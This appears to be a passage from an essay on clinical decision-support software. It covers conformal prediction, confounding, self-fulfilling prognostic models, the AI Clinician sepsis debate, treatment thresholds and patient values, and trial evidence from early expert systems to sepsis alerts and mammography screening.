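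In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout write that, given the same evidence, a statistical rule is at least as reliable as an expert and usually more so. They call this result the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. One of their examples is a formula that predicted the auction price of mature Bordeaux better than wine tasters did.

This is probably because people are good at noticing things but poor at combining them. A doctor may weigh a high temperature heavily on Monday and lightly on Friday, while a formula gives it the same weight every time. The studies are therefore strong evidence against the claim that a clinician makes fewer errors with the same information, but weaker evidence that software should act alone. Many concern psychology and human behavior, not drug treatment, and a formula that beats clinicians where it was developed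 may not do so when the patients or their data differ. The formulas' average advantage was 10%, but in many studies the two did about equally well, and in such cases a hospital loses little accuracy by letting the doctor decide.

Meehl himself described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but his doctor then says he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would disregard the equation, because a broken leg is too rare for the equation to include but is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him from going.

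A doctor may learn something important about a patient that the software didn't take into account. If software recommends levofloxacin for a man with pneumonia, and his wife says that he tore his Achilles tendon the last time he took it, the doctor should choose something else, because tendon damage is a known side effect. An impression that he looks tougher than his age doesn't justify overruling the software, because the doctor can't verify it and nobody knows how it affects his chances.

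The danger is that clinicians treat too many patients as exceptions. If software answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90 patients in 100, a doctor who reverses its answer for 20 of them can at best match its accuracy. Even if those 20 include all 10 of its mistakes, she also makes 10 correct answers wrong, and the total is still 90. To improve on the software, she has to reverse fewer than 20 answers and be right more than half the time when she does. Trials can test whether clinicians are able to do this.

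The example supports keeping a person able to intervene, which is a weaker requirement than keeping the software advisory. A doctor who hears about the tendon can stop that order without having approved every earlier one. But someone has to talk to the man's wife before he takes the first dose, and if the software sends the order by itself, the hospital has to make sure that conversation still happens.

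### Software that declines to answer

One technical response to these problems is to let software act only when its confidence is high, and otherwise refer the patient to a clinician.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a simple form of it. They grouped their networks into panels of two, five or ten and let a panel give a diagnosis only if every member agreed. The panels answered fewer cases than a single network but were right more often when they did answer. The method misses consistent errors, as does asking a language model the same question twice. All the networks misread some of the same chest X-rays, so the panels agreed on the wrong diagnosis for those images.

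Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and other mathematicians developed from the late 1990s, comes with a guarantee. Instead of one diagnosis, the software gives a set of possible diagnoses, and the developer chooses how often the set should contain the true one, say 90% of the time. The procedure works with almost any model that produces probabilities:

1. Set aside some patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use to fit the model. Suppose there are 99.
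2. For each of them, note the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, and subtract it from 1. The result is a score for how surprised one should be. If the model gave the true diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Put the scores in order from lowest to highest and take the 90th. In general, with n patients and a permitted miss rate of α, take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose it is 0.85.
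4. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives the man with pneumonia a 55% chance of bacterial pneumonia, 25% of heart failure, 12% of viral pneumonia and 8% of something else, his set of likely diagnoses contains bacterial pneumonia and heart failure. The two need different treatment, so the software refers him to a doctor. For another patient, with a 96% chance of bacterial pneumonia, the set contains only that diagnosis, and the software could go ahead without a referral.

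If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, his score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set includes his true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets.

But the 90% is an average over patients. Suppose that of 1,000 patients, 900 have healthy kidneys and 100 do not. If the set contains the true diagnosis for 855 of the first group and 45 of the second, it does so for 900 patients in total, or 90%, yet it misses the diagnosis for 55 of the 100 patients with poor kidneys. Developers can restore the 90% for that group by running the procedure on it separately. They would then have to do the same for older patients, for those with allergies and for every combination of these,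 until the groups were too small, which is the reference-class problem again. Vovk showed in 2012 that when records are so detailed that no two are the same, no method can guarantee 90% for every individual record without further assumptions about the data, unless it gives sets too large to be useful.

The average can also mislead about the patients for whom the software would act alone. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 patients get a set with a single diagnosis and the other 400 get longer sets. A 90% guarantee allows 100 misses, and all 100 could fall among the 600. The software would then be wrong about one in six of the patients it treated alone, even though its developers could truthfully report 90% coverage. A hospital should therefore measure the error among the single-diagnosis patients directly and use that figure to set the limit for autonomous action.

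When the software refers a case to a doctor because the record can't distinguish two diseases, she will do no better by reading the same record. She has to find out something new by listening to the man's chest, asking about his swollen ankles or ordering another test.

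## What turns a prediction into a treatment decision

Suppose the doctor has confirmed that the 68-year-old man has bacterial pneumonia, and reliable software reports that 20% of patients like him die within a month. She still doesn't know whether to move him to intensive care. The 20% reflects the care those patients received, which for some included intensive care. To choose, she needs an estimate of his risk with intensive care and another without it. She also needs to know whether he would accept a week of tubes, noise and possible confusion for a better chance of survival.

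The editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* (2022) criticizes algorithms that sort patients by risk on this ground, because a doctor learns that a patient may die but not how to prevent it. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, sets out what is missing as a calculation. In simplified form, the expected value of a treatment t for a patient is:

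V(t) = Σ P(outcome | do(t), patient) × U(outcome)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes, and U is how good or bad each one would be for this patient. The best treatment is the one with the highest V. The term do(t) means the doctor gives treatment t regardless of what she would otherwise have chosen. Without it, P would be the frequency of an outcome among patients who received t, which can be very different. A risk score does not provide the effects of treatments or U.

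### How a helpful treatment can look harmful

The obvious way to learn what a treatment does is to compare past patients who received it with those who did not. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, the treatment cuts the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
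|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

The treatment helps both kinds of patient, yet 25% of treated patients died, compared with 16% of untreated patients, because doctors gave the treatment mostly to people who were already more likely to die. Statisticians call it confounding when existing differences between treated and untreated patients distort a treatment's apparent effect.

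If the hospital recorded severity, an analyst can correct the comparison by applying each death rate to everyone in its row. If all 1,000 patients had received the treatment, 150 severe and 25 mild patients would have died, or 17.5%. If none had received it, 200 severe and 50 mild patients would have died, or 25%. Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore prevent 75 deaths.

This correction, and every more elaborate version of it, depends on three assumptions:

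- No unmeasured confounding. The records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Positivity. Every kind of patient sometimes receives each treatment. If doctors had treated all 500 severe patients, the hospital would have no untreated ones to compare them with.
- Well-defined treatments. A treatment's name in the records stands for one thing. If "fluids" means half a litre over six hours in one ward and two litres in one hour in another, an average effect of "fluids" may describe neither.

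An analyst can check positivity by counting patients, and can investigate how a treatment is defined by reading protocols and talking to staff, but can't establish from records alone that there is no unmeasured confounding. Suppose nobody at the hospital recorded severity, so its records contain only the bottom row of the table. A second hospital, where doctors choose whom to treat by tossing a coin and the treatment itself raises the death rate from 16% to 25%, would have the same numbers in its records. Any statistical method would therefore give the same answer for both hospitals, and that answer would be wrong for one of them.

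Real records have many more columns, but the same problem arises with whatever they still omit, such as how ill a patient looked from the doorway. Weisenthal gives the example of a study of statins that leaves out patients' socioeconomic status. The estimated effect would be wrong, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

A randomized trial solves this problem because it assigns treatment by chance, so both groups have similar proportions of severe cases. But as Weisenthal points out, trials usually measure the average effect on one or two outcomes, while the formula requires the probability of every important outcome for a particular kind of patient.

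Confounding also affects what doctors learn from experience. If a doctor's patients who refuse statins tend to be sicker, she will see more strokes among them whether or not statins work. Weisenthal notes that clinicians rely heavily on observation yet generally make reasonable decisions. He suggests that they supplement observation with knowledge of how diseases and drugs work.

### The asthma rule

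*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues, retells the best-known medical example. In the 1990s a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network ranked the patients most accurately. Another system trained on the same data produced rules that people could read, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

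Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so doctors often sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care. They did so well there that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. The rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death therefore correctly predicted outcomes under existing care. Using it to decide whom to admit could have killed people, because a hospital that sent these patients home would have taken away the treatment that made their risk low.

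The project team decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same asthma pattern, and perhaps others that nobody could see. Caruana and his colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph a doctor can inspect. The asthma pattern appeared again, but this time an expert could remove it.

That is a good argument for readable models, but the repair worked because doctors already knew that asthma was dangerous. A readable graph does not show whether a surprising pattern comes from the disease or from the treatment. If a poorly understood laboratory value appears to protect patients, an expert has no basis for keeping or deleting it.

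### Accurate predictions that cause harm

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients even if it stays accurate after doctors start acting on it. Continuing to measure its accuracy can therefore fail as a safeguard.

Their example is palliative radiotherapy, which is radiation for patients whose doctors no longer expect to cure their cancer. A center that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withholds treatment from the patients radiation would have helped.

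With invented numbers, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiation does nothing for slow-growing tumors.

| | Alive after six months, everyone treated | Alive after six months, model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumor | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumor | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Withholding treatment leads to twenty more deaths. It also widens the gap between the groups, which improves the model's ability to rank patients. A committee that looked only at the AUROC would count this as a success.

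The reverse can also happen. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and a model leads doctors to give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Fifteen people avoid a heart attack, but the AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.56, and the hospital might withdraw a model that was helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could help explain results such as the first Epic sepsis model's low score in Michigan, though the flawed labels described earlier are a more direct explanation in that case.

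A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But the usual response to poor calibration is to recalibrate. The updated model would correctly predict 20% survival, which would make the case for withholding radiotherapy look stronger.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay well calibrated after doctors start using it to decide on treatment only if the doctors treat the same patients as before, or if the changes affect only patients for whom the treatment makes no difference. A useful model changes outcomes, so its original predictions should no longer match them.

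The proofs cover a deliberately simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the new rule is a cutoff. The researchers leave more complicated settings to later work. In simulations, however, they found harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and in some of these the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

Something similar happens without software. As Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, doctors may predict that a patient in a coma will do badly and therefore withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how the same mistake could become hospital policy when a model makes the prediction. Its example is ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the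 blood outside the body when the lungs fail. If a model puts stem-cell transplant patients' chance of survival below 10%, and the hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, these patients will keep dying without it. Better ECMO equipment might since have improved their chances, but the hospital would have no new cases to learn this from.

As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also look for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor predicted outcome. These patients are the most informative, but doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for treating them, which would confound the comparison again.

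These harms can occur even when software only advises. If the radiotherapy model were at A1, with an oncologist making every decision, the same patients would still lose their treatment as long as she trusted the prediction. As with other errors, her review helps only if she knows something the model leaves out, here about the treatment's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly assigning caregivers to have access to the model or not, then comparing how their patients fare. This test would work for both advice and autonomous action.

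### The AI Clinician

If a prediction isn't enough, developers can try to learn the best treatment directly. A well-known attempt is the AI Clinician, described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018).

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), the traditional approach was to give at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight, aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, and add vasopressors if fluids were not enough. Specialists still disagreed about how to balance fluids and vasopressors, and a single pressure target no longer seemed suitable for everyone.

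The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program works out which series of actions earns the most reward. Such programs usually learn by trial and error. This one could not experiment on patients, so it learned from the records of earlier intensive care patients:

1. The researchers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned every block to one of 750 states, each a group of patients with similar measurements.
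2. They sorted what doctors had done in each block by the dose of fluid and the dose of vasopressor.
3. They counted how often each combination of doses, given in each state, led to each of the other states, to survival or to death.
4. They scored survival to 90 days as +100 and death as −100, and calculated which combination gave the best average score in each state.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that, in a second, independent database, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. This evidence has the same weakness as the comparison of treated and untreated patients. Doctors keep raising the dose when a patient isn't responding, so patients who got far more than the recommended dose may have died because they were sicker, in which case the recommended dose would not have saved them.

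The researchers knew this and used a statistical correction called importance sampling. The 1,000 invented patients show how the basic version works. Of the 500 severe patients, 400 received the treatment, so each treated patient counts as 1.25 people. Only 100 of the 500 mild patients received it, so each of those counts as 5. The weighted number of deaths is 120 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 175, as before. For a series of decisions, the weights multiply from one block to the next, so a few patients whose doctors happened to agree with the software at every step can dominate the result. Unmeasured confounding also remains a problem.

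Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised this kind of doubt in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* by using the same sort of evaluation to score a policy of giving no drugs at all, which would be disastrous for patients in septic shock. In most of their runs, that policy scored better than the doctors did.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the method can evaluate a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, and that these patients are the healthiest. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave on average, so a bias toward untreated patients can't explain its score. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from a small part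 of the data, 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

The reply explains the no-drug result, but it also concedes that the method can give a policy a higher score because it is matched with healthier patients. The higher vasopressor doses rule out the crudest form of this bias, but subtler forms could remain.

Two other figures in the reply are also weaker evidence than they seem. The developers simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' usual treatment, and 22.47% of the simulated patients died, compared with 22.5% of the real ones. This shows that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' choices, but it doesn't test what would happen under different ones. The developers also say that they limited the software to actions doctors took fairly often, and that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.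 In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% of patients had received it, so there was little evidence about its effect.

The treatments were hard to define. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels in one of the databases for prescriptions of one vasopressor, norepinephrine. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* tested a related algorithm on sepsis and found that its recommendations could change significantly with the choice of measurements, the length of the time blocks, the reward and the random starting point.

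The developers called their system "nowhere near ready" to direct drug doses and said they had always meant it as a step toward decision support. Later research still faces the difficulty of deciding which treatment is best. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) again estimates the value of AI recommendations from patients' records. In the cases it gives to intensive care physicians, it counts the combination of doses that experts rated highest as the correct answer.

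### The treatment problem and the chat problem

Komorowski and colleagues at least trained their software on whether patients lived. Language models mostly learn from text, and Weisenthal argues that this gives them a different task. He distinguishes the treatment problem, which is to choose the treatment with the highest expected value for the patient, from the chat problem, which is to produce an answer that resembles what a person would write and that users like.

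A chatbot first learns to imitate text, so its advice on statins depends on the text it was trained on. It would probably emphasize side effects if most of that text came from online discussions of them, and repeat the guidelines if most of it came from guidelines. Developers then adjust the model toward answers that users prefer, while keeping it close to the original text-imitating model. Weisenthal cites research in which a chatbot's medical recommendations changed depending on whether a clinician or an insurance agent was asking, even though a treatment's effect on the patient does not depend on who asks.

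Training on hospital notes instead of internet text does not solve the problem. A developer could give a model the part of each note that describes the patient and train it to write the doctor's plan. The model would sound like an experienced physician, but its training would not account for whether the plan worked. Weisenthal objects that such a model copies doctors' habits even if another treatment works better, which is the same objection raised earlier about antibiotic prescriptions.

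Chatbot developers can try different answers on users and retrain the model on the reactions, and a bad answer usually does little damage. To learn when to prescribe statins in the same way, developers would have to randomly give the drug to some patients and not others, follow them for years, and record their heart attacks, their side effects and how they felt about both. Weisenthal considers the main barrier ethical rather than technical. Programs became superhuman at chess by playing huge numbers of simulated games, which was possible because chess has fixed rules that a computer can reproduce. No comparable simulation of a patient exists, for the reasons given earlier.

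Developers could try to learn from follow-up notes instead, checking ten years later who had a heart attack. That again requires the assumptions about confounding and positivity. Weisenthal sees some hope because a medical note is a legal document and should in theory contain the doctor's full justification, and therefore all the confounders. In practice, notes vary widely in how much they explain. He calls the idea a moonshot and warns against letting it overshadow ordinary trials.

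Weisenthal's argument shows that fluent medical advice isn't evidence of good treatment. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer doctors, who also imitate colleagues and follow guidelines. Weisenthal accepts that some imitation is important in medicine, and that a clinician who calculates risks and benefits from a wrong figure for side effects may do worse than one who never calculates. Where good trials exist, a language model that finds and applies their results correctly is using second-hand evidence about effects, as most doctors do. Researchers need to test whether models do this reliably.

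### The treatment threshold

Even if doctors knew a treatment's effects perfectly, someone would still have to weigh them. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for doing this when a doctor isn't sure whether a patient has a disease.

Let p be the probability that the patient has it. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, after subtracting any side effects. Treating one who does not have it brings only a harm H. Compared with doing nothing, the expected gain from treatment is:

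p·B − (1 − p)·H

This is greater than zero when p·(B + H) is greater than H, so the doctor should treat if:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm.

Suppose the man with pneumonia also has a 20% chance of a blood clot in his lung, and no scan is available tonight. A blood thinner would help if he has a clot, but could cause serious bleeding either way. On a scale from 0 to 100, he puts the drug's net benefit at 30 if he has a clot and its harm at 5 if he doesn't. His treatment threshold is therefore 5/(5 + 30), or 14%. Since 20% is higher, he should have the drug, with an expected gain of 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 5 = 2 points.

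The woman in the next room has the same 20% chance of a clot and values the drug's benefit equally. But her brother never recovered from a bleed caused by a blood thinner, and she rates the harm at 15. Her threshold is therefore 15/45, or 33%. For her the drug has an expected loss of 6 points, so she should not have it. Software that sent the same order for both patients would be wrong about one of them, even if its 20% estimate were accurate.

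The formula also shows that a fixed cutoff contains a value judgment. Weisenthal gives the example of American guidelines that recommend a statin above a cutoff such as a 10% risk, which implies that B is nine times H. The right cutoff would be higher for people who mind muscle pain or daily pills more than that ratio assumes, and lower for people who especially fear a stroke. The drug's effect may also vary with age, which changes B even for people with identical preferences.

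B must be estimated from evidence about the treatment's effect, and an error in that estimate makes the threshold wrong too. An analyst who took the first hospital's 25% and 16% at face value would calculate a negative B and conclude that nobody should have the treatment.

### Whether software imposes values on patients

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objects that AI can take this weighing away from patients. As Gundersen and Bærøe (2022) summarize her view in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, if developers fix the values in the software's design, patients lose treatment options and the chance to make their own value judgments. The AI Clinician's reward, for example, is +100 both for a patient who goes home well and for one who survives with severe brain damage, although some people would not consider those outcomes equally good. Komorowski and colleagues wrote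 that they chose 90-day survival because it "is what matters to patients." Survival matters to most patients, but other things matter to them too.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch raise a different objection, which would apply even if software contained no values. They assume that AI systems will one day be more accurate than any doctor, and accept that doctors would then have a duty, other things being equal, to follow them. But they argue that if nobody can understand how a system reached its conclusion, doctor and patient cannot discuss the reasons for it, and in patient-centered medicine they should.

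Some of what a patient needs to know does not depend on the model's reasons. The woman deciding about a blood thinner needs to know how likely a clot is, how often the drug causes bleeding, and what each would mean for her life. An opaque model can estimate her clot risk, and trials can supply the bleeding rate. Bjerring and Busch's objection is strongest against software that outputs only "treat," because she then has nothing to compare with her own priorities. The objection also applies when the estimate surprises the doctor, who can't explain it to the patient.

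The reply to McDougall is that someone can ask patients what they value and enter the answers into the software. In shared decision making, a clinician explains the reasonable options and their risks, finds out what matters to the patient, and chooses with them. Software could help by presenting the options clearly and calculating a threshold from the patient's own numbers. Weisenthal adds that a chatbot can help someone work out what they want for as long as that takes, which a doctor with a full schedule may not be able to do.

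The evidence that this works is thin. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 studies, of which only six were experiments. Thirty were conceptual papers and 20 were observational studies, mostly about the attitudes of doctors and patients. The reviewers conclude that AI can clarify options and match recommendations to individual values, but list neglect of patients' preferences among its main risks. They found no literature on software that predicts what patients would want, though they did not search for it specifically. That gap matters in intensive care, where many patients are too ill to answer questions.

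Giorgetti and colleagues note that doctors, too, often neglect shared decision making because they lack time or training, and that a doctor may be tempted to choose the treatment with the longest life expectancy for a patient who would prefer a better quality of life. But a doctor can notice the patient's reaction and change the plan, while software needs a way to receive the patient's answer.

The objection about values is stronger for some treatments than for others. Few people with bacterial pneumonia would refuse an antibiotic that is likely to cure them, and their thresholds for taking one are probably all low. A hospital could let software order the antibiotic without overriding many patients' values, provided it asked about allergies and past reactions. But two well-informed people with the same cancer can reasonably disagree about whether to choose surgery or radiation.

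Patients may want a person to decide. One study in the 2026 review asked people who had undergone bowel surgery about software that would make predictions for surgeons during operations. They saw it as an adviser rather than a leader, trusted the surgeon with the final decision, and wanted surgeons to be able to go against its recommendations. Those views concern surgery, and people who already let an insulin pump adjust their doses overnight might answer differently.

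## What trials of decision-support tools have found

Advice from software helps a patient only if it is good, the clinician acts on it and the action improves the patient's health. If software recommends a reduced dose of levofloxacin for the 68-year-old man with pneumonia, researchers can check whether experts agree with the dose, whether his doctor prescribes it, and whether he recovers with his kidneys unharmed. A tool can do well on one of these measures and make no difference to the next. Testing accuracy on old cases is cheap, so it is the most common kind of study, while trials that follow patients are much rarer.

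### The early expert systems

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, wrote a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. It used figures for how common each of seven diagnoses was and how often each caused particular signs, and combined them in the same way as the table for the teenager Sean's chest pain. In a 1972 test on 304 patients, the program correctly diagnosed 91.8% of them, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each patient.

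A much larger study followed in 1986, with 16,737 patients at eight centers. Doctors' first diagnoses were correct for 45.6% of patients before they had the program and 65.3% afterward. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and deaths among all patients fell by 22%. Few later tools have reported gains this large on all three measures. But the study compared two periods instead of assigning patients at random, and the program came with structured forms and feedback for the doctors, which could have improved diagnosis without a computer. The program never became routine. Filling in the forms took effort, and hospitals elsewhere often found the program less accurate on their own patients, an early example of distribution shift.

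MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It applied several hundred if-then rules that its developers had written with specialists. In a 1979 evaluation, eight experts graded treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who or what had proposed them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Ten cases are too few to show that MYCIN was better, and no patient in the evaluation was treated on its advice. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. To consult it, they had to type answers to a long series of questions on a terminal that was not connected to the patient's record.

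INTERNIST-I, a diagnostic program from the University of Pittsburgh, covered about 500 diseases across internal medicine. Its developers tested it in 1982 on 19 difficult published cases with a total of 43 confirmed diagnoses. The program found 25, the patients' hospital doctors found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35. The developers concluded that it was not reliable enough for clinical use, partly because it could not reason about anatomy or the order in which symptoms appeared.

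Randolph Miller, one of those developers, and his colleague Fred Masarie criticized the whole approach in a 1990 article on the demise of the "Greek Oracle" model, in which a doctor typed in the facts and waited for a diagnosis. They objected that this wasted the doctor's skill, since she knows far more about the patient than she can type. They wanted her to direct the program by asking narrower questions, such as which findings would distinguish two diseases. Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef proposed something similar three decades later.

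The early systems therefore failed mostly in practice, after passing tests of accuracy. MYCIN matched the specialists in testing, but that could not help patients whose doctors had no time to consult it.

### Reminders and alerts in the electronic record

Simpler software spread instead, such as reminders built into the electronic record that appear while the doctor is writing an order, so she doesn't have to look for them. By 2010 researchers had run dozens of randomized trials of such tools. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management* reviewed 55 of them and found that the software improved care in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, but patients' outcomes in only 11 of the 36 that measured those. The outcomes were typically indirect, such as laboratory values.

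*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials, most of them randomized, with about 1.2 million patients. The software raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the typical control group, about 39% of patients received that care, so the average gain would raise the share to about 45%, still less than half.

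The gains were 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination and 7.1 for documentation. Individual trials differed much more, with the top quarter reporting gains of 10 to 62 points. Kwan and colleagues found that software did better in children's care and where few patients had been receiving the recommended care beforehand, but they could explain little of the variation even after accounting for both factors.

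Two design features were associated with larger gains. Gains were 4.8 points larger for tools that made doctors record a reason for declining a recommendation than for tools that did not. They were 4.4 points larger for tools that let doctors carry out the recommended action within the software, which suggests that moving from A1 to A2 in Liu and Liu's scheme makes advice more effective. Both comparisons are between different trials, though, so the tools or hospitals may have differed in other ways.

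The tools typically improved patients' outcomes very little. Thirty of the trials reported yes-or-no clinical outcomes, such as whether patients reached a blood pressure target, had a bleed or died. The median improvement was 0.3 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar called the systems' performance disappointing.

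Even when software improves care, the effect on patients' outcomes can be too small for most trials to detect. Suppose a recommended treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 8%, and 40% of patients already receive it. The overall death rate is then 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 10, or 9.2%. If software raises the share of patients who receive the treatment by 5.8 percentage points, the death rate falls to about 9.08%. That is about one life saved for every 860 patients, a worthwhile benefit from a cheap reminder. But a trial would need nearly a million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If a trial of a few thousand patients finds no measurable benefit, that is therefore only weak evidence that a reminder does nothing.

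The other obstacle is that clinicians often don't use the advice. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, as summarized by the blog Healthcare Economist, found that the average uptake of decision support was 34.2%. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported uptake. When a trial finds no effect and does not report uptake, readers can't tell whether the advice was bad or clinicians ignored it.

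### Alerts for sepsis and for patients at risk of dying

Learning systems can flag patients for whom no simple rule exists. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of sepsis software in emergency care, and only three went beyond diagnostic accuracy to measure what happened after hospitals turned on the alerts.

The best known of the three concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. The version in use issued alerts only after a sign of organ dysfunction. It alerted in about 7% of encounters, whereas the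 first Epic model alerted on 18% of patients in Michigan.

The outcome study, which Adams, Henry and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, followed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the risk of dying in the hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the others.

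Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study compared faster responses with slower ones, rather than alerts with no alerts. A patient with a high fever and an obvious wound infection is easy to recognize and probably easier to treat. Another has heart failure, confusion and no fever, so the doctor hesitates, but his chances would have been worse even if she had responded at once. Adams and colleagues adjusted for the severity they could measure, but unmeasured confounding remains possible. The study supports the claim that patients did better when clinicians responded promptly to correct alerts, but it cannot show how many lives a hospital would save by installing TREWS.

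A trial in a single Thai hospital assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine-learning alert. In the alert group, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving in the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. At three hours, the gap was about 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the alert changed what clinicians did, but earlier antibiotics don't by themselves show that more patients survived.

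Randomized evidence on deaths exists for other alerts. In December 2024, Arabi and colleagues reported a trial of electronic sepsis screening in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals, with about 60,000 patients. The wards switched on the alert at different, randomly chosen times. After adjustment, the risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The software used a simple score based on vital signs and mental state, so such a result doesn't always require machine learning.

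Earlier in 2024, Lin and colleagues published a randomized trial from Taiwan of a machine-learning system that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The system warned doctors about hospital patients who were likely to die. Of the 15,965 patients in the trial, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group died within 90 days. The confidence interval came close to including no effect, so another trial could easily find a smaller benefit. Most of the reduction was among patients with high-risk recordings, who also received more intensive care if their doctors saw the alert.

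Fewer patients died in the Taiwanese trial even though the alert only estimated risk and didn't tell doctors what to do. Presumably doctors re-examined flagged patients and found something they could treat. That is a good case for keeping software advisory, because the alert drew attention to patients and doctors still examined them and decided on treatment.

### Mammography and colonoscopy

Some of the strongest trials have been of image reading. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The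 radiologists saw the software's findings while they read.

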